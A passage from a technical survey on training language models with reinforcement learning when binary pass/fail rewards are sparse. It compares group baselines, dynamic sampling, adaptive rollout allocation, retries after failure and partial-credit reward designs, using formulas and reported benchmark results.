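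Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tried the same +1 and −1 with four rollouts per task and got the opposite result. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fixed values reached 53.9% and GRPO reached 56.3%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed values reached 24.2% and GRPO reached 28.4%. In a follow-up experiment on Llama, removing the groups in which every rollout was wrong improved the training reward more than any other change they tried. They argue that GRPO does well largely because it ignores those groups.

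Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues sampled 1,024 tasks at a time, so even if 69% of the groups had zero variance, more than 300 mixed groups would remain. In the GRPO run that Nie and colleagues logged, each step averaged four groups, and only about one was mixed. With so few mixed groups, even a poor update from the other three might be worth having. Trainers can also keep sampling until they have enough mixed groups, but Nie and colleagues did not test this.

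### How much of the gain was format and length

A score of 25.5% before training is low for a model of this size. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B, an older and slightly smaller model, starts at 57.5%.

Results in the appendix suggest that Qwen3.5-9B could already solve most of the questions before training. Nie and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 200 random test questions, with a limit of 512 tokens. The untrained model's single-attempt accuracy was 81.4%. After training, it was 85.3% with GRPO and 93.2% with the fixed reference. The fixed reference therefore led GRPO by 7.9 points in this test, compared with 45.4 in the main results.

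The main results used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, whereas the appendix used random sampling. This difference alone is unlikely to explain why Qwen3.5-9B scored 56 points lower with greedy decoding, since in Hou's experiment the untrained model scored higher with greedy decoding (42.3%) than with sampling (21.4%).

Answer format and length are more plausible explanations. The grader looks for the answer after a marker of four hash signs, and training capped responses at 256 tokens. A model that works out the right number but runs out of tokens, or puts the number somewhere else, gets a reward of 0. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on failed training runs, lists the answer extractor and the format reward among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero.

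If this is what happened, much of the 48-point gain came from learning to finish in time and mark the answer correctly. That would fit the result for GRPO with groups of eight, which ended at 81.7%, almost exactly the untrained model's score with 512 tokens.

It would also help explain why the fixed reference did so well. If most failures share a fault, such as running too long, then penalising every failure discourages that fault even in groups with no successes. GRPO can discourage it only through mixed groups. One could measure how much format and length contributed by rescoring all the trained models with greedy decoding, a longer limit and a grader that accepts the answer anywhere.

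This weakens the case that a fixed reference helps a model solve problems it could not solve before, but not the finding that most training groups had zero variance, since the rewards in those groups were identical. The paper's other experiments do not supply the missing evidence. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, the fixed reference beat GRPO 36.8% to 31.8% in a single-run comparison with groups of four. With groups of eight and three runs each, GRPO was ahead, 32.3% to 29.3%, and the fixed-reference runs ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B scored 17.4% on GSM8K both before and after training with the fixed reference. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 11.3 points and Qwen3-8B by 17.6, but neither had a GRPO run for comparison.

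### The limit that every baseline shares

The average update under the fixed reference is easy to work out. Since the average reward is $p$, the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2r-1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The −1 drops out on average, as any constant baseline does. RLOO's average update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$, so the two methods have the same average direction. That average already includes the zeros from zero-variance groups, which the mixed groups offset. The fixed reference doubles the average update and spreads it over every group. Nie and colleagues show that the all-wrong groups contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$ of this doubled update, which also raises the chance that at least one rollout in a group succeeds.

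But the gradient of $p$ shrinks as $p$ does. The success probability is the sum of the probabilities of all correct attempts, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big]$$

The whole expression goes to zero as $p$ does, unless the average on the right grows without limit. For example, in a policy with one parameter that sets the log-odds of success, the gradient is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the success probability is 50%, about 0.01 when it is 1%, and about one millionth when it is one in a million.

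GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not prevent the gradient from vanishing at ordinary group sizes. For very small $p$, a group of 16 contains a lone success with probability about $16p$. The average update in the one-parameter policy is then about $3.87p$, which is larger than without the division but still goes to zero with $p$. GRPO's objective is steep near $p = 0$ only in the limit of very large groups, which would contain some successes even at small $p$.

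*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that, for any input, the expected gradient is close to zero when the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy is small, whether the policy is nearly perfect on that input or nearly always fails. The same holds for PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates for the batch as a whole, so inputs with more varied rewards still dominate.

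Penalising failures cannot supply a solution the model has never found. If a policy stores a separate score for each possible attempt, lowering the score of one failed attempt spreads its lost probability over all the others in proportion to how likely they already are. When the success probability is 0.1%, about 0.1% of the lost probability goes to correct attempts and the rest goes to other failures. In a neural network, attempts share parameters, so penalising one failure can also make similar failures less likely. This works well when those failures share a fault, such as excessive length, and the model can already do the rest. In the bookings exercise, penalising four broken merging steps does not show the model what a correct one looks like.

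More sampling can still find a solution if the success probability is low but not negligible. A run of 128 failed attempts may be bad luck, since this happens 28% of the time when the true success probability is 1%. If the probability is one in a million, a trainer who samples 16 rollouts at a time will need an average of 62,500 groups to see the first success, whatever baseline they use.

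## Getting a signal while the reward stays binary

Most tasks that give no signal in a small group have success rates far above one in a million. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning. The model solved 26.5% of them with a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it found at least one correct answer to 81.3%. The difficulty for most of the problems was therefore finding correct answers without too much sampling and making good use of them. Several methods try to do this while still rewarding only a full pass.

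Many of these methods change how much each rollout counts, which is less drastic than it may sound. Suppose that on some task the successes get an average advantage of $a_+$ and the failures get $a_-$, and that advantages depend only on the group's rewards. By the formula for the gradient of $p$ above, the average direction of a correct attempt is $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$. The average direction of a failed one is $-\nabla_\theta\, p/(1-p)$, because the two must cancel when weighted by how often they occur. The average update per rollout is therefore

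$$p \cdot a_+ \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} \;-\; (1-p)\cdot a_- \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p} \;=\; (a_+ - a_-)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

RLOO has $a_+ = 1-p$ and $a_- = -p$, so the factor $a_+ - a_-$ is 1. Other choices make the update larger, smaller or noisier, and they change how much weight each task gets relative to the others. Leaving aside clipping and adjustments for length, the average update on a single task still points towards more full passes as long as $a_+$ is above $a_-$.

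### Discarding the groups without a signal

The most direct remedy is to discard the zero-variance groups and sample more. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this dynamic sampling. In that paper's run, each step needs 512 groups of 16 rollouts. The trainer samples a batch of tasks, counts the correct answers in each group, drops every group with 0 or 16 correct, and keeps drawing new tasks until it has 512 mixed groups. It then computes the advantages with GRPO's usual formula and updates the model.

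Dynamic sampling keeps the groups that would have supplied GRPO's gradient anyway, in the same proportions of easy and hard tasks. It therefore works like enlarging the batch until it contains enough useful groups. Yu and colleagues worried mainly that updates would get noisier as the model mastered more of its tasks, and dynamic sampling prevents this, but it doesn't make successes on hard tasks more common.

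If a share $z$ of groups has zero variance, dynamic sampling needs $1/(1-z)$ times as many rollouts to fill the batch. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, found that $z$ rose from about 60% to over 80% during a GRPO run with groups of eight. Dynamic sampling would then need about 2.5 times as many rollouts early in the run and over five times as many later. Plots that count only updates don't show these extra rollouts.

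Xu and Ding also work out the cost of staying with one task until it has produced both a success and a failure. With probability $p$ the first attempt succeeds, and the wait for a failure then averages $1/(1-p)$ further attempts. Otherwise the wait for a success averages $1/p$. Counting the first attempt, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

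They present this as what DAPO's method requires, but DAPO drops the task and draws another. The table compares the two rules, assuming for the second that every task has the same success probability.

| Success probability | Attempts until one task shows both results | Attempts per mixed group of 16, discarding the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,008 |

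On hard tasks the two rules require nearly the same number of attempts, since almost all of them are needed to get the first success. The formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so a trainer would also need about 100 attempts to get a failure on a task the model solves 99% of the time.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30% on the AIME 2024 competition. Four changes to clipping, length penalties and the averaging of the loss raised this to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. They report that total training time hardly changed, because the run needed fewer steps and generation time depends mostly on the longest responses. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is only two or three problems, and part of dynamic sampling's effect may depend on the earlier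 changes.

Later tests found much less benefit. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO averaged 45.9% on four benchmarks, against 45.3% for GRPO with four rollouts per task and 46.1% for GRPO with eight. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. Dynamic sampling did not improve the results, and DAPO did best overall with it switched off. I would not conclude from this that filtering is harmful in general, because puzzles of one kind may be similar in difficulty, and a training set like that has fewer zero-variance groups to remove. But the result does suggest that the eight-point gain in the original paper is not typical.

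### Spending more attempts on hard tasks

Reinforce-Ada, the method of Xiong and colleagues, gives hard tasks more attempts instead of dropping them. In its sequential version, the trainer samples a few rollouts for every task in the batch, then samples more in rounds for the tasks that haven't yet met a stopping rule, up to 32 rollouts per task. One stopping rule requires enough correct answers. A second, "balanced" rule requires enough correct and enough incorrect ones.

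The trainer then picks four rollouts from each task's pool for the update, half of them correct where possible. The baseline is the average reward over the whole pool, which estimates the success probability better than an average over four. The update takes the same compute as in GRPO with groups of four, so all the extra compute goes to generating text.

Sampling until the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. If every attempt counted equally, a task would therefore get a weight of $1/p$, which is the slope of $\log p$. The goal on a single task is still to raise $p$, but across tasks the trainer is now maximising the average of $\log p$ instead of the average of $p$. Going from 1% to 2% on one task counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on another. (Picking four rollouts from the pool removes this weight, so the method's derivation multiplies it back in.)

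Another version avoids the rounds by estimating each task's success rate from earlier training, with either a small network or a running count. It allocates rollouts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\hat p}$ and multiplies the advantage by the remaining factor of $1/\sqrt{\hat p}$. The running count starts from a small positive guess, so the estimate never reaches zero, even for a task the model has not yet solved.

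These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 600 steps, with the average time per step where Xiong and colleagues give it:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 45.3% | 102 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 46.1% | – |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 47.3% | – |
| DAPO | 45.9% | – |
| Reinforce-Ada, enough correct | 46.1% | 228 |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | 47.6% | 290 |
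| Reinforce-Ada, estimated rates | 46.5% | 128 |

The balanced version matched GRPO with 16 rollouts per task while generating about 8 to 10. It scored 2.3 points higher than GRPO with four rollouts, but each step took 2.8 times as long. On the 7B model, it gained 1.3 points and took 1.6 times as long. The gains on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were also a little over one point.

The balanced rule needed fewer rollouts in the middle of training, then more again after about 300 steps. By then the model solved most tasks so reliably that failures were rare, and the trainer used its extra rollouts to find them. This seems to have been worthwhile, since the balanced rule outperformed the other rule on all four models.

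These experiments leave out the hardest problems, because Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem before training and removed any problem with no correct answer. A problem with a 5% success probability has a 44% chance of being removed, although the method should be good at such problems. The cap of 32 attempts also limits the method. At a success probability of 1%, going from 4 attempts to 32 raises the chance of seeing a success from 4% to 28%, but at 0.1%, 32 attempts give only a 3% chance.

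### A running estimate in place of the group

A group serves two purposes in GRPO: it supplies rollouts to learn from, and it supplies the baseline. Xu and Ding separate the two. Their method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), samples one rollout per task and compares it with a running estimate $\hat v$ of the model's success rate on that task:

$$A = r - \hat v$$

If $\hat v$ is 0.1, a failure gets an advantage of −0.1 and a success gets +0.9, with no other rollouts needed. The trainer then normalises the advantages over the whole batch. The fixed reference in the previous section also scores each rollout alone, but it treats a failure on an easy task the same as a failure on a hard one.

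The estimate comes from two counts per task, one of successes and one of failures, which shrink before each new result so that older results count for less. If the counts are 0.8 and 7.2, then $\hat v = 0.1$. A shrinking factor of 0.875 reduces them to 0.7 and 6.3. A success then makes them 1.7 and 6.3, raising $\hat v$ to 0.21, while a failure makes them 0.7 and 7.3, lowering $\hat v$ to 0.09. The factor depends on how much the policy has changed since the last attempt at the task, and the memory covers the equivalent of 8 to 25 attempts.

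SPO also samples each task with a weight of $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$, which favours tasks the model solves about half the time. The constant ensures that the others are still sampled sometimes.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter as a tool. At each step, GRPO used 256 tasks with eight rollouts each, and SPO used 2,048 tasks with one each. On five mathematics competitions, the average single-attempt accuracy was effectively a tie, at 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO. SPO did better when the most frequent of 32 answers counted (63.8% against 60.4%), and its pass@k was about 2.4 points higher on average.

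The other benefit is speed, because a group-based method has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, which can take a long time when the model uses tools. In a simulation, SPO collected a batch 4.35 times as fast by starting 48 attempts and keeping the first 24 to finish. However, if hard tasks need long attempts, this rule discards some of the successes most useful for training.

Before training, SPO attempts every task eight times to set its first estimates. If all eight attempts fail, which happens 92% of the time at a success probability of 1%, $\hat v$ starts at exactly 0. Until an attempt succeeds, the estimate stays at 0, every failure has a raw advantage of $0 - 0 = 0$, and the trainer samples the task one eleventh as often as a task with a success rate of 50%. The first success gets the largest possible raw advantage, so SPO does learn from it, but successes on such tasks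 will be rare.

### Weighing successes against failures

On a hard task, most of the rollouts in a mixed group are failures, and two papers argue that these have too much influence. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make the argument against dynamic sampling. They prove that discarding zero-variance groups multiplies the average advantage of the successes by $\alpha^+$ and that of the failures by $\alpha^-$:

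$$\alpha^+ = \frac{1}{1-p^{G-1}} \qquad\qquad \alpha^- = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}$$

At a success probability of 10%, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92 with groups of eight, and 1.00 and 1.26 with groups of 16. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard tasks the model mostly learns to avoid the failures it has seen and learns too little from the rare successes.

The theorem is correct, but I don't think the conclusion follows from it. In groups of eight, 48% of the failures on such a task are in groups with no successes, where their advantage is zero. Discarding those groups removes the zeros from the failures' average advantage, which nearly doubles in size. The advantages in the remaining groups don't change, so the pull towards successes and the push away from failures still have equal total weight, as in plain GRPO.

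Their remedy does change this balance, because it doubles the advantages of correct answers in groups where fewer than half are correct. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with groups of 16 and compared each method's best checkpoint on seven mathematics benchmarks. For both models, the remedy scored about five points higher on average than DAPO, GRPO and a third variant. Pass@k rose by a similar amount, so the model was not just repeating a few solutions. This is good evidence for giving rare successes more weight. To show that dynamic sampling caused the problem, one would also have to apply the same doubling to plain GRPO and find a smaller gain.

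Hysteretic Policy Optimization, introduced in *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the same balance by multiplying every negative advantage by a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and leaving the positive ones unchanged. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, and it divides the loss by the average response length instead of each response's own. An adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, with a minimum of 0.4, so the weight rises towards 1 as the model improves. None of these changes requires extra rollouts.

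They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on TeleLogs, a set of fault-diagnosis tasks for 5G networks, after a round of supervised training. The final rewards and response lengths were:

| Weight on failures | Reward | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

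With a weight of 0 on failures, the model learned only from its successes and ended up guessing in 16 tokens. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 did best. Gan and colleagues doubled the successes, which has the same relative effect within a group as a weight of 0.5 on the failures, so the two papers' settings are similar, though their tasks differ.

Sana and colleagues justify turning the failures down by saying that failures dominate because there are more of them. This argument has the same gap as before, since subtracting the group mean already gives successes and failures equal total weight. The formula at the start of this section suggests a different reason why one can turn the failures down without losing much progress. On a task with a success probability of 10%, RLOO's average update is $0.9\,\nabla_\theta\, p$ from the successes and $0.1\,\nabla_\theta\, p$ from the failures. The failures carry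 half of the total weight but supply only a tenth of the progress, because the model can fail in many ways and the pushes away from them largely cancel.

The results on Countdown were mixed. With four numbers to combine, a 3B Llama model reached 0.54 after 200 steps with the adaptive version and 0.40 with GRPO, but after 1,000 steps both were at 0.58. On a 7B Qwen model, the adaptive version was still ahead at 1,000 steps (0.65 against 0.58). On the 1.5B model, which had the most trouble with the task, it was slightly behind GRPO at 200 steps and slightly ahead at 1,000. Weighting failures differently can speed up learning from mixed groups, but it has no effect on a group with no success, because every advantage there is zero and stays zero when multiplied by $\alpha$.

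### Training on second attempts

Under a binary reward, the slow program in the bookings exercise and the one that crashes both score 0, but the slow one is easier to repair. If the model sees its slow program and tries again, it may well think of sorting the list first, whereas the crashed program gives it little to build on. Second attempts can reveal this difference without partial credit.

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPO, a method based on this idea. After the usual rollouts, the trainer takes some of the attempts and puts each in a new prompt with the original task. The model writes eight new answers to each prompt, the verifier checks them, and the trainer updates the model on both the original attempts and the new answers. A near miss gives more signal than a hopeless attempt because it is more likely to lead to a mix of correct and incorrect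 answers.

Three additions keep this stable. The trainer also replays correct attempts, and uses more of them when the model starts turning them into wrong answers. It subtracts a penalty each time the model does this, so a reward can fall below 0, but only a full pass earns a positive reward. It also selects tasks of medium difficulty more often.

With Qwen3-4B, CIPO averaged 64.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 59.8%. CIPO generates twice as many rollouts, so the fairer comparison is with GRPO given twice its usual number. GRPO then reached 59.7% with more tasks per step and 61.1% with more rollouts per task, which is still 3.3 points below CIPO. On code, Seed-Coder-8B solved 30.3% of LiveCodeBench with CIPO and 29.5% with GRPO.

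The gain depends on all the parts of the method. When Ren and colleagues removed any one of the three additions, or took the replayed attempts only from the untrained model, the average fell to 61.0% or lower, which is no better than GRPO with more rollouts. Without the penalty, it fell to 57.4%. So simply showing a model its failures and training it on the corrections may not help at all.

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses second attempts in training a model to repair real software. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands for up to a hundred steps, then submits a change, which the verifier tests. If the change fails, the trainer restores the project to its original state and starts a second attempt, with the failed change and the test output added to the prompt. The test output shows the model how the first attempt failed, which CIPO does not do.

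Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a later success does not change the earlier failure's reward to 1. The method groups all attempts at the same task together. If eight first attempts all fail, GRPO gets no signal from them. If one of the eight second attempts then succeeds, the larger group has one success in 16, which gives the method a signal.

The group gets another attempt only when the first one fails, so the baseline is no longer independent of the rollout it scores. This can bias the average update. Liufu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments rather than a guarantee.

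Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 4,518 tasks and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. All models were given the test output before a second attempt, so the two-attempt scores can't be compared with ordinary results on this benchmark.

| Model | First attempt | Within two attempts | Second attempt, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
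| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

The first column matters most because it shows that practice at recovering also helped the model solve issues on the first attempt. Part of this gain may come from extra data. Both methods started eight attempts per task, but FC-SWE added one for every failure, which means 60% more attempts when the model succeeds 40% of the time. Still, the test output itself seems useful. With two attempts allowed, the untrained model and the GRPO model did better starting afresh than when shown their first failure, while the FC-SWE model did better when shown it.

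### The success that has to come from somewhere

All of these methods need at least one full pass among the attempts that the compute budget allows. Second attempts can make this more likely if the model succeeds more often after a failure than on its first attempt. If the chance of success after a failure is 5% on a task where first attempts almost never succeed, eight second attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one full pass. But the message that test 4 failed does not explain how to merge the bookings, so it won't help a model that has no workable approach. For such tasks, the trainer first has to raise the success probability another way, for instance with a warm-up on partial credit.

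## How partial credit supplies a signal when full success is rare

A fractional reward can rank attempts even when none fully succeeds. Suppose four programs for the bookings exercise pass 0, 3, 4 and 9 tests. Their binary rewards are all 0, so their advantages are also 0. Their pass rates are 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, which give GRPO advantages of about −1.23, −0.31, 0 and +1.54. The update makes the last program more likely and the first two less likely.

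Partial credit only needs a difference in scores within the group. If an attempt gets score $v$ with probability $q_v$, the chance that all $G$ attempts tie is

$$\Pr(\text{zero variance}) = \sum_v q_v^{\,G}$$

With only two possible scores, this is the earlier formula for binary rewards. More possible scores make ties rarer only if failures receive different scores. A model that writes the slow program 95% of the time produces a tied group of eight about 66% of the time, as often as under a binary reward with a success probability of 5%. Programs that don't compile also tie because they all score 0. This is one reason some trainers add small scores for code that parses or runs.

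### One extra test can count as much as a full pass

Suppose a problem has 50 tests and four rollouts pass 25, 25, 25 and 26 of them, giving pass rates of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so GRPO's advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give the same advantages, so one extra test moves the model as much as the group's only full pass would.

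This happens because GRPO's formula standardises the rewards, which removes both their level and their scale. For any constant $a$ and any positive $b$,

$$\frac{(a + b\,r_i) - \text{mean}(a + b\,r)}{\text{std}(a + b\,r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $a$ is 0.50 and $b$ is 0.02. (Many programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in this example shrink by about 1%.)

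RLOO keeps the scale, so its advantages are 50 times smaller for the one extra test than for the full pass.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, +1.00 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.007, −0.007, −0.007, +0.02 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 1.00 | −0.61, −0.61, −0.51, +1.73 | −0.17, −0.17, −0.15, +0.49 |

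In the last row, one rollout passes every test, and the rollout that passes 26 now gets nearly the same negative advantage as those that pass 25. So GRPO amplifies a small difference in partial credit only when the group contains no larger difference.

The amplification helps if the 26th test reflects a real improvement, because GRPO learns from it at full strength while RLOO barely changes the policy. Raising RLOO's learning rate would not change the relative weight of this improvement, because groups with a full pass would still count 50 times as much. But if one of the 50 tests depends on timing and passes half the time whatever the program does, four otherwise equal programs will differ on that test in about seven groups out of eight. GRPO will turn each chance difference into full-sized advantages. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but they add a lot of noise.

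### When passing more tests leads to a full pass

Getting an update is only useful if it eventually makes full passes more likely. A simple model shows when it should. Suppose an attempt passes test $k$ with probability $q_k$, independently of the other tests, and a separate parameter $\theta_k$ sets the log-odds of each. The success probability is the product of all the $q_k$, and the slopes of the two goals are

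$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_k} = p\,(1-q_k) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{frac}}]}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{K}$$

With ten tests that each pass half the time, the success probability $p$ is about 0.1%. The slope of $p$ with respect to each parameter is about 0.0005, while the slope of the expected pass rate is 0.025, about 50 times as steep. The two gradients point in the same direction because every test is equally hard. If training on the pass rate raises each test's pass probability $q_k$ to 0.9, the success probability reaches 35%, and 97% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one full pass. The trainer could then switch to the binary reward.

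The two directions differ when one test is much harder than the rest. Suppose nine tests pass 90% of the time and the tenth passes 1% of the time. Full passes are rare mainly because of the tenth test, and the slope of $p$ is about ten times as steep for its parameter as for any other. The slope of the pass rate, however, is about nine times as steep for each easy test as for the hard one. Early updates that follow the pass rate would therefore mostly improve the nine tests the model already passes nearly every time.

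Real tests aren't independent either. In the bookings exercise, the slow approach passes nine tests by sacrificing the tenth. The next section therefore looks at measurements of how well pass-rate updates point towards full passes in practice.

### Weights, gates and dependencies

One remedy for the hard tenth test is to give it more weight. The weighted reward is

$$R_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(y), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

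and the plain pass rate is the case where every weight is $1/K$. MiMo, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is an example of training with weights that depend on the difficulty of each test.

The simple model above suggests making the weights proportional to $1/q_k$. The slope of the weighted reward, $w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)$, is then proportional to $1-q_k$, which is the direction that raises $p$ fastest. The hard test would get 91% of the total weight, and a program that passed only the nine easy tests would score 0.09 instead of 0.9. However, a weight makes no difference on a test that no rollout in the group passes, and a test that almost no rollout passes would get the most weight even though it may be faulty.

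Another change is to withhold partial credit from attempts that do damage. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, do this for changes to existing software. Their tests come in two kinds. Some check the requested behaviour and fail on the original project, and others check behaviour that already worked. Let $s_k$ be the result on the $k$th of the $K$ requested checks and $e_i$ the result on the $i$th existing one. The reward is

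$$R_{\text{gate}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{every } e_i = 1] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0. The gate therefore keeps the model from earning reward for new behaviour that breaks old behaviour. An unchanged project also scores 0 because it fails all the requested checks. But if every rollout in a group breaks something, they all score 0 and the group gives no signal.

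A third change deals with checks that depend on one another. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVE*, build each task from several related changes that developers once made to a real project, and they record which changes depend on which. Let $\ell_v$ be the share of tests passed for change $v$. The credit for that change is

$$c_v = \min\Big\{\ell_v,\ \min_{u \,\in\, \text{parents}(v)} c_u\Big\}$$

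where the parents are the changes that $v$ depends on. A change with no parents simply gets $\ell_v$. The average of the $c_v$ is the "Graph Credit".

For example, suppose a task is to add a column to a database, then a function that reads the column, then a web page that displays the result. An attempt passes half the tests for the column, all the tests for the function and three quarters of those for the page. The plain average is 0.75. Graph Credit caps the scores for the function and the page at 0.5, because both depend on a column that passed only half its tests, so the overall score is 0.5.

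Across 16 combinations of a model and a coding tool, plain scores on the *WEAVE* benchmark averaged 10.5 percentage points higher than the capped Graph Credit scores. When the team shuffled the changes within each dependency graph, the gap fell to 1.6 points, so most of it comes from the real dependencies rather than from taking minimums.

For training, *WEAVE* combines four terms:

$$R = 0.15\,R_{\text{plain}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{graph}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{bin}} - 0.1\,R_{\text{reg}}$$

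Here $R_{\text{plain}}$ is the share of requested tests passed, $R_{\text{graph}}$ is Graph Credit, $R_{\text{bin}}$ is 1 if the task is fully solved, and $R_{\text{reg}}$ penalises breaking existing behaviour. Enough new progress can outweigh this penalty, which would not be possible with a gate.

GRPO can undo this balance on the hardest tasks. Suppose no rollout in a group gets the first change working at all, so Graph Credit is 0 for every rollout, and no rollout breaks anything. Then only the plain term differs between rollouts. Standardising the rewards cancels that term's weight of 0.15, so the advantages are the same as those from the plain pass rate. Rollouts again earn full-sized advantages for passing downstream tests when the first change doesn't work, in the groups where the cap should matter most.

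### Results from hard starting points

Puzzles provide the clearest contrast between an easy and a hard start. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate videos of puzzles being solved. In Maze, the video must trace a path to the goal. In FlowFree, it must connect pairs of coloured dots on a grid without crossing paths, and in Sokoban it must push boxes onto targets. A program checks the finished video against the rules. The team first trained the model on videos of correct solutions, then used GRPO with groups of 16.

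The graded rewards differ by puzzle. The Maze reward multiplies a score for connecting start to goal by a score for respecting the walls, so a path that runs through walls gets little credit even if it reaches the goal. The FlowFree reward is a weighted sum: 0.35 for leaving the given dots in place, 0.30 for keeping each colour connected, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between the dots. The Sokoban reward gives equal weight to the boxes' final positions and the share of moves that are legal.

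The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. The last column shows results for a control, in which the model was trained for five more passes through the correct solutions without reinforcement learning.

| Puzzle | Before RL | Binary reward, 1,000 steps | Graded reward | More imitation instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 | 69.0 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
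| Sokoban | 2.9 | – | 6.1 | 2.7 |

On Maze, the model already succeeded two-thirds of the time, and the binary reward did as well as the graded one. On FlowFree, the score stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% at every checkpoint with the binary reward, but more than tripled with the graded one. The graded run trained on all three puzzles together, so it may have differed from the binary runs in more than the reward, but the control shows that more examples alone would not have produced the gain.

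Zhu and colleagues attribute the flat FlowFree result to the lack of successes within groups, but that can't be the full explanation. If every puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about a third of groups of 16 would contain at least one success. More likely, the model solved a few easy puzzles often and the rest almost never, which would leave far fewer useful groups, consistent with Jensen's inequality.

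The gain on FlowFree also came from completing more puzzles, while the average attempt improved little. A measure of overlap between generated grids and reference solutions rose only from 42.4 to 44.0. Small improvements in nearly correct grids can turn many of them into full solutions.

A full pass can also be rare because the check is too strict. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long past conversations, using stored notes. Their single graphics card could fit only four rollouts per group. At first the reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, plus up to 0.2 for using the right format. The exact-match part stayed at 0 for several hundred steps.

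They then replaced exact match with F1, which measures the overlap in words between the answer and the reference. If a share $P$ of the answer's words appear in the reference and a share $R$ of the reference's words appear in the answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

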